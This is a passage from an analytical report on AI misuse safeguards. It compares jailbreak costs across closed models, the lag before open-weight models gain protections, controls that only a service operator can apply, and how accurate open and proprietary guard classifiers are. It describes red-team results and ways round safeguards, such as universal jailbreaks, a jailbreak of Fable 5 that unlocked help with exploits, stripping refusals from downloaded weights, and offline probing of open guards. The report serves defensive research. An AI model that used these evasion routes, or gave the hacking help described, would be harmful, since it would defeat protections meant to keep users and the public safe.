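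This average has a weakness, because ten slight variations on one idea count as ten discoveries. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated what an attacker would spend to find a single reliable jailbreak. In their model, the attacker tries candidates one at a time, tests each on 8 requests, confirms the promising ones on 103, and stops at the first success. The cost is roughly

$$\text{price per attempt} \times \text{attempts per candidate} \times \text{candidates tried before one works}$$

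With invented figures of 5 cents per attempt, 20 attempts per candidate and one working candidate in 50, the estimated cost is $50. The real calculation also raises the estimate when the successful candidates resemble one another. The two methods can give very different figures. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts Grok's cost for hacking at $24, while the single-jailbreak estimate is $206. The estimates also rise if the attacker skips the quick first test, with the median cost across the five areas going from $164 to $925 for Grok and from $393 to $3,300 for Gemini. The models ranked in the same order under every setting the team tried, so the ranking is much more robust than the cost estimates.

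FAR.AI's estimated attack cost of $14,200 for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is a minimum, because none of the 1,000 randomly sampled candidates worked. If more than about 0.3% of all possible candidates worked, a sample that size would contain at least one of them at least 95% of the time. An attacker would therefore probably have to try more than 330 candidates on average, which FAR.AI converts into the $14,200 minimum. The same minimum applies wherever FAR.AI found no working candidates, so it reflects the size of the test and can't show which of the two models is better protected.

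The result also applies only to this kind of attack, because the team left out the often more powerful methods that adjust an attack in response to the model's answers. Even without those methods, expert selection made a large difference. In at least one area, 77% of the expert's candidates worked on Grok, compared with 6% of the random ones. The expert did best in the same areas where random search had done well, so a cheap automated test seems to be a good guide to where a skilled attacker would succeed.

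Biology was the one area where random search found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models. This result is weaker evidence than the others because the automated grader missed a third of the successful biology jailbreaks that people had identified. If it missed a third of every jailbreak's successes, even one that always worked would score about 67%, below the 75% needed to count. The misses can't have been that uniform, because ten of the expert's candidates passed in biology on the older Grok 4.3. In the separate virology test described earlier, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 99.5% of hazardous questions.

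### Differences among closed models

All four models on the leaderboard are closed, and their developers can all run filters and ban accounts, so public weights cannot explain why the cost of breaking them varies more than a hundredfold. Someone turned away by one closed service can try another, and breaking Grok 4.5 would cost less than a month of many software subscriptions. This weakens the common assumption that closed models are protected. An open-weight release adds less risk if a closed service with similar abilities is already this easy to break, though the closed service's developer can still fix the weakness.

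Safeguards can also get worse between versions. FAR.AI's random search found more universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 than for Grok 4.3, although the biology jailbreaks that the expert had found in the older model were gone. F5 Labs, part of a company that sells security products, recorded a similar decline on CASI, its own scale of resistance to attack. Grok 4.3 scored 70.28 and Grok 4.5 scored 45.20, the lowest of any model on the scale in August 2026.

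Some open-weight models did well on that scale. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra came fifth, only 0.03 points behind Claude Opus 5. But the most capable ones mostly did badly, as these F5 Labs rankings of 31 models show:

| Open-weight model | Rank in capability | Rank in security |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 4 | 24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 6 | 28 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 9 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 10 | 22 |

Nemotron isn't in this table because it fell outside the top ten in capability. Its score shows that an open-weight model can resist prompts about as well as some of the best closed services, but not that one can do so while also being among the most capable models. MiniMax-M3 comes closest to doing both.

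### How long experts need

AISI measures the same kind of difficulty in working time, which rose roughly 40-fold in its biological misuse tests, from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours. It concluded that safeguards were improving but still had vulnerabilities. The stakes are high in biology because AISI found that current models are up to 90% better than human experts at helping to troubleshoot laboratory experiments.

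Seven hours of work at an assumed $200 an hour costs $1,400, a tenth of FAR.AI's minimum for the best-protected models. The two results are compatible because they cover different systems and because a specialist, unlike FAR.AI's random search, learns from each failed attempt. But the comparison is a good reason not to treat $14,000 as the price a skilled attacker would have to pay.

Fable 5's suspension in June 2026, three days after its launch, shows how quickly a strong safeguard can fail and recover. The US government acted because of a jailbreak that unlocked help with hacking, and Anthropic dealt with the problem before restoring access on 1 July, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak when it tested Fable 5 in mid-July, but a test in the second week of June might have given a different result.

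### Weights alone against whole services

Like Artificial Analysis's Safety Index, most of these comparisons test an open-weight model on its own and a closed model with its host's added protections, so they can't show which company better trains its models to refuse harmful requests. CAISI did not test Z.ai's own service and warned that results there might differ, especially for safeguards.

The comparison is generous to GLM-5.2, because CAISI left its trained refusals in place and someone who runs the weights can remove them.

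Testing the closed models with their filters off but their trained refusals intact would separate the effect of training from that of the filters. CAISI already runs US models in this configuration when it measures capability, so it could publish how often they refuse in those runs. Outsiders usually can't run this test, because they need the developer to switch the filters off.

### Four dates for one safeguard

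We can use these tests to fill in the four dates for resistance to agentic hacking. Let *c* be the hacking ability of Claude Opus 4.6. Let *s* mean that a model, or the service around it, still blocks agentic hacking when someone tries simple workarounds. Because *s* is defined by the outcome, an open-weight model could in principle meet it without a service around it.

| | Date | How firm |
|---|---|---|
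| First closed model at *c* | February 2026 (Claude Opus 4.6) | Fairly firm, but possibly December 2025 |
| First closed model at *c* with *s* | Between April and 1 July 2026 | Weak |
| First open-weight model at *c* | 16 June 2026 (GLM-5.2) | Firm for short tasks |
| First open-weight model at *c* with *s* | None found by 29 September 2026 | Censored, and based on few models |

Both government institutes matched GLM-5.2 to Opus 4.6, although AISI did so only on short tasks. Irregular, a private testing company, also put the two models in a similar range in *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, but found GLM-5.2 less reliable. GLM-5.2 solved none of Irregular's long attack scenarios. Irregular placed GPT-5.2, from December 2025, in the same range. Measuring from that model would lengthen the capability lag from four months to six.

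The date of the first safeguard on a closed model is the hardest to establish. Opus 4.6 had nothing that blocked hacking requests, so the safeguard came after the capability. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April. But they tested it months later, by which time OpenAI could have strengthened its safeguards, and they sent requests for information and advice, not long agentic tasks. The best evidence on agentic tasks is for Fable 5 and comes largely from Anthropic itself. Because of the June jailbreak, 1 July is a safer date to use for that model than its launch date.

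Among open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 clearly lacked the safeguard, because testers didn't need to get around anything. Including GLM-5.3 moves the end of the observation period from late July to 29 September, but this relies solely on a competitor's evidence. MiniMax-M3 might resist simple attacks, but F5 Labs' general ranking doesn't show that it does so for agentic hacking, or that it reaches *c*.

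The capability lag is therefore about four months. The safeguard lag is at least 90 days if it starts on 1 July, and at least about five months if it starts in April. Depending on which date is right, this lower bound is just below or just above the capability lag, so these data don't yet prove that safeguards take longer than capability to reach open weights. The bound is low partly because closed developers took two to five months to add the safeguard themselves. If no open-weight model released by the start of December has it either, the lag is at least five months even when counted from 1 July, but nobody has tested those models' safeguards in this way.

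The unprotected period began on 16 June and had lasted at least 105 days by 29 September, or about three and a half months.

The calculation is simpler at a higher level of capability, but the key safeguard test is missing. Fable 5 launched with a flawed safeguard against hacking. In December, AISI judged Kimi K3.1 Pro about as capable at hacking as Mythos 5, which is the same model as Fable 5 without those safeguards. Moonshot had published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, five months after Fable 5's launch. If the weights lack a comparable safeguard, a second unprotected period began that day. Moonshot tried to limit the model's hacking skills by cutting training data, but this doesn't settle whether the period was unprotected, because AISI measured the skills that remained.

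For biology, the date when closed models gained safeguards is earlier and easier to find. Timm and colleagues trace the strongest current safeguards to the classifiers that Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and the layered defences that OpenAI added to ChatGPT Agent that July. The date when open-weight models reached the same capability is unknown, because nobody has matched open-weight and closed models on the practical laboratory help that those safeguards block. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answers more sensitive questions than US models, which shows a difference in protection, but without that date the difference can't be converted into a lag in months.

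## Safeguards that exist only while someone controls the service

Developers of closed models can recall a model, patch every copy and monitor all use. None of this is possible for downloaded weights, so open-weight models' lag on these three safeguards can't be measured in months. Other safeguards can be restored, but only if the person running the model adds them or a company hosting it imposes them.

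### What closed developers run

Fable 5 has most of these controls. Its classifiers send certain risky requests about hacking, biology, chemistry and distillation to a weaker model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* reports that, by Anthropic's count, this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions.

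Anthropic sets the hacking classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a jailbreak that gets slightly past them tends to reach only harmless or borderline material. The drawback is that ordinary programmers' requests go to the weaker model more often.

A filter that checks exchanges as they happen can miss an attack spread over many innocent-looking conversations, so developers also keep records of past use and look for patterns in them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* explains that the company keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it can study jailbreaks and shut down successful attacks, even though the policy puts it at a disadvantage with customers. OpenAI added monitoring to GPT-6 Astra that can stop potentially unauthorised activity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful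 cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI also monitors the reasoning its models write out before they answer.

A developer that detects misuse can ban the account. AISI lists bans among the measures that require control over access, and Tse and colleagues add that providers can limit how fast an account sends requests. Bans are stronger when the developer also checks identities, because otherwise a banned user can open another account.

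Identity checks also let developers give some people more access than the public gets. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes a pilot that began in February 2026 and gave defenders trusted access alongside baseline safeguards for all users. The programme is now called Daybreak Access and has two tiers, Blue and Red. OpenAI tells individual applicants to check their identity verification, hardware security keys and account security settings. Anthropic's equivalent is its restricted access to Mythos 5.

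Control of the service also lets a developer fix a safeguard for everyone at once. In the June 2026 jailbreak of Fable 5, Amazon researchers got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks this technique in more than 99% of cases, and every customer had it when the service returned. The new classifier also flags harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic later also used this control to loosen its biology classifier, rewriting the rules behind it to allow more harmless uses and then retraining it.

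Withdrawing access is the bluntest control. Anthropic received the government's order at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, and Willison lost access four hours and 38 minutes later.

Most of the evidence that these controls work comes from the companies that run them. For instance, after the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI tested its production safeguards and concluded that they would have prevented it, Axios reports. The safeguards were off during the attack because OpenAI was testing the models, so even a closed model has these protections only while its developer keeps them on.

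### What remains after a download

| Control | Documented example | Who can apply it to downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5 | Nobody |
| Patching every copy | Anthropic's new hacking classifier | Nobody |
| Monitoring all use | Anthropic's and OpenAI's misuse monitoring | Nobody |
| Input and output filters | Fable 5's classifiers | Whoever runs the model |
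| Rerouting to a weaker model | Fable 5's fallback to Opus 4.8 | Whoever runs the model |
| Logging | Anthropic's 30-day retention | Whoever runs the model |
| Account bans | Bans by closed providers in general | Hosts, for their own customers |
| Identity checks and vetted access | OpenAI's Daybreak, Anthropic's Mythos 5 | Hosts and download sites |

As Tse and colleagues note, corrected weights help only where people choose to install them. A hospital would probably install them, but someone who benefits from the fault would keep the old version.

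Some methods can partly replace monitoring. Tse and colleagues suggest that developers watch for abuse of comparable closed models, which may resemble what people are doing with downloaded ones, and track modified versions that others post publicly. Developers can also put identifying marks in a model's weights or in the text it produces, though a determined user can remove them. These methods may reveal a new kind of misuse, but they won't show who is running a private copy or what they ask it.

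Withdrawing a closed model also achieves less when downloadable models can do the same thing. Anthropic gave the one exploit from the Amazon report to eight other models, and all of them could reproduce it, including Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot's open-weight K2 series. Taking Fable 5 offline for nearly three weeks therefore did little to prevent people from obtaining that exploit. Anthropic had an interest in showing that the jailbreak was minor, but its list of models is specific enough for others to check.

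Developers can also limit a model before release, as Moonshot did by cutting hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training. Constantin reports that on a test of exploiting real software flaws, which Moonshot designed and ran itself, a version trained with the material solved 90.5% of tasks and the released version solved 81%. Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%, so cutting the material removed about a sixth of the improvement over K3.

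Filters, rerouting and logging can still work when someone runs an open-weight model as a service, but they restrict only the people using that service. A school that runs a model for its pupils can filter their questions, keep records and send risky requests to a smaller model. The pupils can't switch any of this off, so the protection against misuse by them may be as good as on a closed service. These safeguards don't prevent misuse by the school itself, or by a pupil who downloads the same weights at home.

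### Why some lags are undefined

The safeguard lag for withdrawal can't be measured in months, however long we watch, because no open-weight model can have this safeguard. If a developer can switch a model off everywhere, people can't run it independently.

Averaging the lag for this kind of safeguard with other lags is misleading however it is done. Suppose, with invented figures, that comparable refusals reached open-weight models after 6 months and a comparable downloadable filter after 12, and that 24 months have passed since a closed developer first showed it could withdraw a model.

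| Treatment of withdrawal | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Leave it out | 9 months |
| Count the 24 months so far | 14 months |
| Count it again a year later | 18 months |

The 9-month average leaves out a protection that open-weight models will never have. The other two averages rise by four months a year whatever open-weight developers do, so they could make an improving field look as though it is falling behind. The Kaplan–Meier method doesn't solve the problem either, because its curve would level off with a third of the safeguards still missing whether the last one was late or never coming.

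It makes more sense to report these controls separately. Withdrawal, universal patching and complete monitoring can be reported as absent. For filters, the measure is the date when one of comparable accuracy became available to download, but it needs to be reported with the share of people who use the filter. For bans and identity checks, it is more useful to report the share of a model's hosts that apply them. The same weights can have a filter at one host and none at another, so a single date for the model would be wrong for one of those hosts.

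Counting missing controls doesn't measure how much protection is missing. Anthropic describes its safeguards as imperfect layers that work together, but nobody has published how much misuse each layer prevents. Losing the ability to ban accounts may matter a lot for casual misuse but very little for a group that already uses stolen identities.

### How far model size keeps people on hosted services

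A serious objection to treating open weights as unprotected is that the largest models need so much hardware that most people will use them through a host. A host can filter, monitor and ban much as a closed developer can.

Kimi K3 is the best example. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists 2.8 trillion parameters, of which the model uses 104 billion for each token. This reduces the computation required but not the memory, because the next token may need different parameters. The weights take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026), or about 4.5 bits per parameter, so they are already heavily compressed and people can't shrink them much further without risking worse performance.

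According to NeuronFeed's summary of a Mozilla report, serving K3 takes at least eight machines with eight graphics processors each. Renting those 64 processors at an assumed $3 per processor-hour would cost $192 an hour, or about $4,600 a day. *月之暗面宣称Kimi K3是“每人可用”的大模型，实则最低入场券200万* (张, 2026) puts the minimum cost of entry at 2 million, presumably in yuan, which would be a little under $300,000.

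Hosted access is far cheaper than renting processors for anyone with a modest amount of work. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many hosts, offered K3 from seven providers on release day. Willison found that most charged $3 per million tokens of input and $15 per million of output, the same as Moonshot. Renting the 64 processors for an hour costs as much as 64 million tokens of input at that price.

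Moonshot itself stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled K3, because demand for the model had overwhelmed its computing capacity, according to *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026). Businesses also find it hard to run models themselves. In a May 2026 survey of 1,494 developers who were adding AI to their applications, those using open models often named deployment, scaling and infrastructure as difficulties, but rarely the models' performance. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* adds that 51% of the developers using open models ran them in production, compared with 63% for closed models.

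So model size protects against misuse by people with little money or skill, if hosts use their control of the service to enforce safeguards. It is a weaker barrier against an organised group, for three reasons.

The figure of 64 processors is for a service that has to answer many people quickly. An attacker may need only one slow copy. Twenty of Nvidia's H100 processors, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, can hold K3's weights with a little room to spare, and would cost $60 an hour at the same assumed price. A single machine with eight of the newer B300 processors has about 2.3 terabytes of memory and can also hold the weights. Running the model at a useful speed with long conversations would take more hardware, but a criminal group that expects a large ransom might still easily afford it.

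A company that serves K3 receives every prompt and can filter it. A company that only rents out processors knows who is paying and how much computing they use, but it normally doesn't look at what its customers' software is doing, so it can't filter individual requests. It could still check identities and refuse or ban suspicious customers.

Model size also becomes less of a barrier as smaller models improve. If models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year, and the largest open-weight models trail it by four to six months, size keeps a given level of ability off home computers for roughly another six to eight months at most. Some abilities may spread faster. Constantin reports that DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on Moonshot's exploit test, compared with 33.3% for K3, whose weights had come out less than three months earlier. If V4.1-Flash is much smaller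 than K3, as its name suggests, then by October that skill no longer required a model as large as K3. This is one company's test of a rival's model, and neither score measures how well the models would do against a defended network.

### What hosts do with their position

Hosts set their own rules. NVIDIA, for example, offers a trial of K3 under its own terms of service. Such terms can give a host grounds to remove a customer, but they don't show whether the host looks for misuse or how often it acts.

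Moonshot kept some influence over large hosts through K3's licence. According to Willison, a business that sells access to models must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if it and its affiliates had revenue above $20 million over any 12 consecutive months. Moonshot could use those agreements to require filters or identity checks. But the clause itself concerns revenue, and it exempts small hosts, which may have the least money to spend on monitoring. Modified versions on sharing platforms also don't reliably keep the original model's restrictions on use, Tse and colleagues report.

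The government institutes have done little testing of hosted open-weight models, which would show what protection customers get. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's models itself, so its results don't measure the filters at commercial hosts. AISI didn't use the developers' own services for the open-weight models in its July study. If it used commercial hosts, they let through a large set of hacking tasks, but if it ran the weights itself, the result doesn't apply to hosts. The joint test of K3 is slightly more informative because it was run through a host.

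Many customers also ask hosts to run altered models. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* reports that Fireworks, one of the companies that offered K3 on its first day, attributes more than 95% of its traffic to models specialised on customers' own data. Even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, as Tse and colleagues note, so protection on these services may depend more on the host's filters than on the original developer's training. A host could test each customer's version before serving it, which would be an advantage over private use, but testing would add cost and delay to the host's product.

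Competition limits how much misuse any one strict host can prevent. If six of K3's seven initial providers had blocked requests for working exploits, a user could have gone to the seventh at about the same price. Shared rules among hosts, or a licence condition that applied to all of them, would close that gap for hosted use. Even without these measures, strict hosts help because people who misuse a model on impulse may not bother to look for another provider.

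### How much open-model use runs through hosts

Together AI reports handling more than 400 trillion tokens a month, and Fireworks reports more than 40 trillion a day, or about 1,200 trillion a month. Constellation Research, which collected these company figures, expects businesses to adopt open-weight models faster than they start running models on their own machines. That supports the view that hosts will be able to see much of what companies do with open weights.

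Turning those volumes into a share also requires knowing how much people use models privately, which is much harder to measure. *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*, on Mozilla.ai's blog, points out that OpenRouter's data cover only models offered through its managed service. Models with fewer than 15 billion parameters run on ordinary graphics cards and some standard processors, so much of their use doesn't appear in such data. Download counts don't measure this use either, because someone may download a model once and run it for a year, or never run it.

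Surveys and market reports mostly do not measure what proportion of open-model use a host could monitor. Keenable's *There is no single open-vs-proprietary share* collected fifteen published figures from seven publishers for the share of AI use that goes to open models, none of which gives that proportion. The figures range from 11% to 79% because some measure companies' workloads, some count organisations that use any open model, and others count tokens on one service. SlashData's 79% is a share of developers, half of whom use both open and proprietary models.

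That proportion probably varies widely by model. It should be high for K3, which few people can run at home, and low for a model that fits on a laptop. An average across all open-weight models would therefore be a poor guide to the ones with the most dangerous abilities, and it would depend heavily on how one counted small models doing routine work such as sorting documents.

Even a good figure for K3 would describe ordinary use better than misuse. Suppose 95% of its traffic ran through hosts with strong filters. The remaining 5% would not be a random sample, because people blocked by the filters have the most reason to pay for a private copy. For them, the price of running the model privately and the behaviour of the most permissive host are what matter.

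## Open guard classifiers compared with proprietary ones

A guard classifier is a separate model that screens what users send to an AI model, what the model answers, or both. It is the easiest to share of all the controls a host can apply, because a developer can publish one for anyone to download. In OpenAI's own tests, its open guard classifiers came close to its proprietary one at general content moderation. Nobody has shown that an open classifier comes close to Anthropic's proprietary one at screening for chemical and biological weapons content.

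### How a guard classifier decides

Developers train most guard classifiers on labelled examples of harmful and harmless text. Real examples are slow to collect, and *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic had a language model write examples instead. The team began with a constitution, a plain-language list of permitted and restricted topics. For chemical weapons, it permitted explanations of high-school chemistry and restricted advice on purifying controlled chemicals. The model wrote questions and answers on both kinds of topic. The team then added translations, paraphrases and known jailbreaks so the classifier would also learn to recognise disguised requests.

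A trained classifier turns each text into a score, and the system blocks the text if the score passes a threshold. Shieldstral, an open classifier that the French company Mistral released in August 2026, does this with a yes/no question. An operator might ask whether a message promotes violence. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, give the formula that converts the model's raw values for the two answers into a score between 0 and 1:

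$$s = \frac{e^{z_{yes}}}{e^{z_{yes}} + e^{z_{no}}}$$

If the raw values are 2 for "yes" and 0 for "no", the score is 0.88, above the 0.5 threshold Mistral used.

Many older guards learned a fixed list of harm categories and must be retrained if the list changes. Shieldstral's operators can instead rewrite the question it answers, which is useful because a message that is fine in a security research tool may be harmful on a mental-health site. OpenAI's open gpt-oss-safeguard reasons step by step through a written policy before it answers. That takes more computing, and *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) warns that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate.

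An activation probe is a tiny classifier that takes as input the protected model's activations, the internal numbers it produces as it processes a request, instead of the text itself. Because the model has already computed these activations, the probe adds little computation. But each probe works with only one model, while a guard that takes text as input can protect any model.

### Why small false-alarm rates matter

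Lowering a classifier's threshold catches more harmful requests but also flags more harmless ones. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) reports results at two thresholds for an activation probe that detects hacking misuse. Reflection AI, an American developer of open-weight models, built the probe. On single requests about hacking and security, the higher threshold caught 67.6% of the harmful requests and flagged 2.0% of the harmless ones, while the lower threshold caught 78.7% and flagged 5.7%.

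A false-alarm rate of a few per cent may sound tolerable, but nearly all of a popular service's traffic is harmless. Suppose a service handles a million requests a day, 100 of them are harmful, and its classifier catches 95 of those. The false-alarm rate then determines almost everything about who gets blocked:

| False-alarm rate | Harmless requests blocked per day | Share of blocks that are correct |
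|---|---|---|
| 5% | About 50,000 | 0.2% |
| 0.38% | About 3,800 | 2.4% |
| 0.05% | About 500 | 16% |

The two lower rates correspond to figures that Anthropic has reported. Its 2025 classifiers raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a refusal rate of 0.05% for a newer system. Even at 0.05%, the service in the example blocks about five harmless requests for every harmful one, so an operator who banned every flagged account would mostly ban innocent people.

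Errors also add up over a long session. At an error rate of 0.05% per exchange, a harmless session of 200 exchanges has about a 10% chance of at least one interruption, if the errors are independent.

Some developers therefore use a cascade, in which a classifier that needs little computing screens everything and passes suspicious cases to a better one. In Anthropic's newer system, a probe flags about 5.5% of traffic for the second stage. Nearly all of these flags are false alarms, but they only add some computing, because the second stage clears about 99 in every 100.

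### Open guards since 2023

| Guard | Developer | First release | How it decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Meta | 2023 | Labels from a list of harm categories |
| WildGuard | Allen Institute for AI | 2024 | Fixed labels |
| ShieldGemma | Google | 2024 | Score against a policy the operator can change |
| Granite Guardian | IBM | 2024 | Yes or no for each of several risks |
| Qwen3Guard | Alibaba | 2025 | Safe, controversial or unsafe |
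| gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI | October 2025 | Reasons through the operator's policy |
| Shieldstral | Mistral | August 2026 | Score for the operator's yes/no question |

Two of these classifiers had notable new versions in 2025. Llama Guard 4 checks images as well as text, and ShieldGemma 2 checks only images.

Newer guards aren't necessarily larger. Shieldstral has 3 billion parameters, compared with 12 billion for Llama Guard 4. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) reports that the model needs one graphics processor with 16 gigabytes of memory. OpenAI's guard comes in versions with about 20 and 120 billion parameters.

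Reflection's probe is the newest addition, from November 2026. It has about 350,000 trainable parameters and works with Beam, Reflection's 501-billion-parameter model. Beam's weights came out on 16 October, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch.

### What the closed developers run

Anthropic has published the most detail. For its first classifiers, it invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak and offered up to $15,000. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody got the model to answer all ten questions about weapons with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. That prototype refused too many harmless requests. A more practical version refused over 95% of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers, but it added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

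Cunningham and colleagues then compared four designs, again with people trying to get help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight questions:

| System | Added compute, relative to the first row | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Production requests refused |
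|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads prompt and answer together | 150% | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 28% | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Cascade that starts with a probe | 3.5% | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The compute saving is large and fairly certain, but the security improvement is less certain because the last system's rate is based on a single vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. At the first system's rate, that many attempts would find 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and would find one or none by chance about 12% of the time. Experts working outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

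The classifiers on newer Claude models cover more topics. Anthropic says on its support site that Fable 5.2, the latest in its line, runs classifiers on every request. It says those on Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 cover hacking, biology, distillation and the development of advanced language models, and also check files, search results and anything else the model reads. At launch, Fable 5's biology classifier blocked almost all biology questions. In Anthropic's own tests, the retrained version from August 2026 sent about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model.

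OpenAI describes how its classifiers work but discloses few results. For biology and self-harm, a small, fast classifier picks out content on the topic, and a larger model called Safety Reasoner then checks that content against a detailed policy. In some launches, OpenAI has used as much as 16% of its total compute on this kind of safety reasoning.

Google has deployed activation probes in Gemini to detect hacking misuse. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that a cascade of a probe and a language model, with the language model used for only about 8% of cases, made fewer errors in tests than either alone, although the margins of error were wide. They also acknowledge that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

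### Accuracy on shared tests

The clearest direct comparison comes from OpenAI, which tested its open guards and Safety Reasoner on the same material. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) gives these results:

| | Internal test with several policies at once | OpenAI's 2022 moderation set (F1) | ToxicChat (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
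| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b (open) | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b (open) | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner (proprietary) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |

F1 combines the share of harmful texts that a guard catches with the share of the texts it flags that are actually harmful. On the two public sets, the open models are level with Safety Reasoner or slightly behind. On the internal test, the larger open model trails by about six points and the smaller by about nine. That test is harder because an answer counts only if the guard gets every policy right. It may also favour Safety Reasoner, since OpenAI built both.

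Calvi and colleagues at Mistral, a competitor of OpenAI, also tested gpt-oss-safeguard. Across Mistral's text benchmarks, which include both public sets, Shieldstral and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b each averaged an F1 of 84.9%. On policies designed to differ from Shieldstral's training categories, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b scored higher, with 94.1% against 91.3%. The comparison includes ten other guards, but no proprietary ones, and it omits Granite Guardian.

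Scores like these don't show whether a guard would be usable on a busy service. Suppose half the texts in a test are harmful, and a guard catches 85% of them but also flags 15% of the harmless ones. Its F1 is 85%, about the same as Shieldstral's average. On the service with a million requests a day, it would block about 150,000 harmless requests. An operator could raise the threshold to block fewer, but F1 at a single threshold doesn't show how many harmful requests the guard would then miss.

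### Evasion, false alarms and cost

Reflection's probe is the open-model safeguard most like the classifiers that developers of closed models use. In transcripts of long AI agent sessions, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages. Kimi K3 caught 72.7% when Alfano and colleagues gave it a written policy and used it as a guard. But the test labels came from the same automated procedure as the probe's training labels, which gave the probe an advantage. On single requests, Kimi K3 and two other open-weight models separated harmful from harmless better than the probe did at low false-alarm rates.

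To test resistance to evasion, Alfano and colleagues replayed attacks that the security company Gray Swan had found against Beam. The share of attack attempts that succeeded without an alarm fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. At least one attack still worked for 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours tested, down from 77. Gray Swan's automated attacker had received no feedback from the probe, so it could not adapt to it the way a real attacker who noticed the blocks would.

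Here are the probe's results beside those of Anthropic's newest published system:

| | Anthropic's cascade | Reflection's probe |
|---|---|---|
| Protected model | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (closed) | Beam (open-weight) |
| Harm covered | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Hacking |
| Attack test | People attacked the live defence for about 1,700 hours | Replay of earlier attacks |
| Harmless use interrupted | At most 0.05% of requests | 0.56% of coding sessions |
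| Cost | 3.5% of the older system's overhead | 0.6% less output, with one extra processor |

The false-alarm figures may be closer than they look, because a rate of 0.05% per request would interrupt about 0.5% of sessions if a typical session contained ten requests. But the figures come from different kinds of traffic and cover different harms, so they can't show which system makes fewer mistakes.

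The probe's overhead also depends on how you count it. The 0.6% figure is for a model running on four graphics processors, with the probe on a fifth processor. If you count the fifth, output per processor falls by about 20%. If the probe instead shares one of the four, total output falls by 4.8%. Both setups had 64 people using the model at once.

Attackers can download an open guard and test disguised requests against it offline, as often as they like, without anyone banning their account. Sharma and colleagues withheld some details of Anthropic's classifiers for security reasons, which developers who publish their guards largely can't do. But researchers can also study an open guard and find its weaknesses. How much this difference matters is unknown, because nobody appears to have published a test in which the same people spent equal time attacking open and proprietary guards.

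### Biology and hacking coverage

The open guards are weakest in the highest-stakes domains. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-safeguard without adding any biology or cybersecurity data. Shieldstral's training covered weapons and hacking among dozens of other topics, but Mistral tested it mainly on general moderation. An operator could write a detailed biology policy for either model, but these evaluations don't show whether the model would then recognise a dangerous step in a laboratory procedure. Alfano and colleagues leave biological weapons to future work, which they expect to require new training data, policies and tests.

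Even two classifiers specialised for hacking can be designed to block very different requests. Anthropic's four-part scheme for Fable 5 ranges from prohibited uses, such as ransomware, to harmless ones, such as installing security updates. Anthropic aims to block all prohibited uses and high-risk professional work, including penetration testing, in which a security tester attacks a system with its owner's permission. Reflection's policy treats penetration testing as harmful only when the purpose is malicious. This lets Reflection's customers do more security work, but it also gives attackers who hide their purpose a better chance of getting past the classifier.

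There is little outside evidence on proprietary guards, and nearly all of it concerns the whole service. CAISI tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the June 2026 repair and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, according to Anthropic. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, which also suggests the safeguards are strong. But neither test can separate the effect of the classifiers from that of the model's trained refusals. Outsiders can't download Anthropic's classifiers, so comparing them directly with Shieldstral would require Anthropic's help.

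### How long open guards took to catch up

The lag depends on what the guard has to do:

| Function | First known proprietary use | First comparable open version | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
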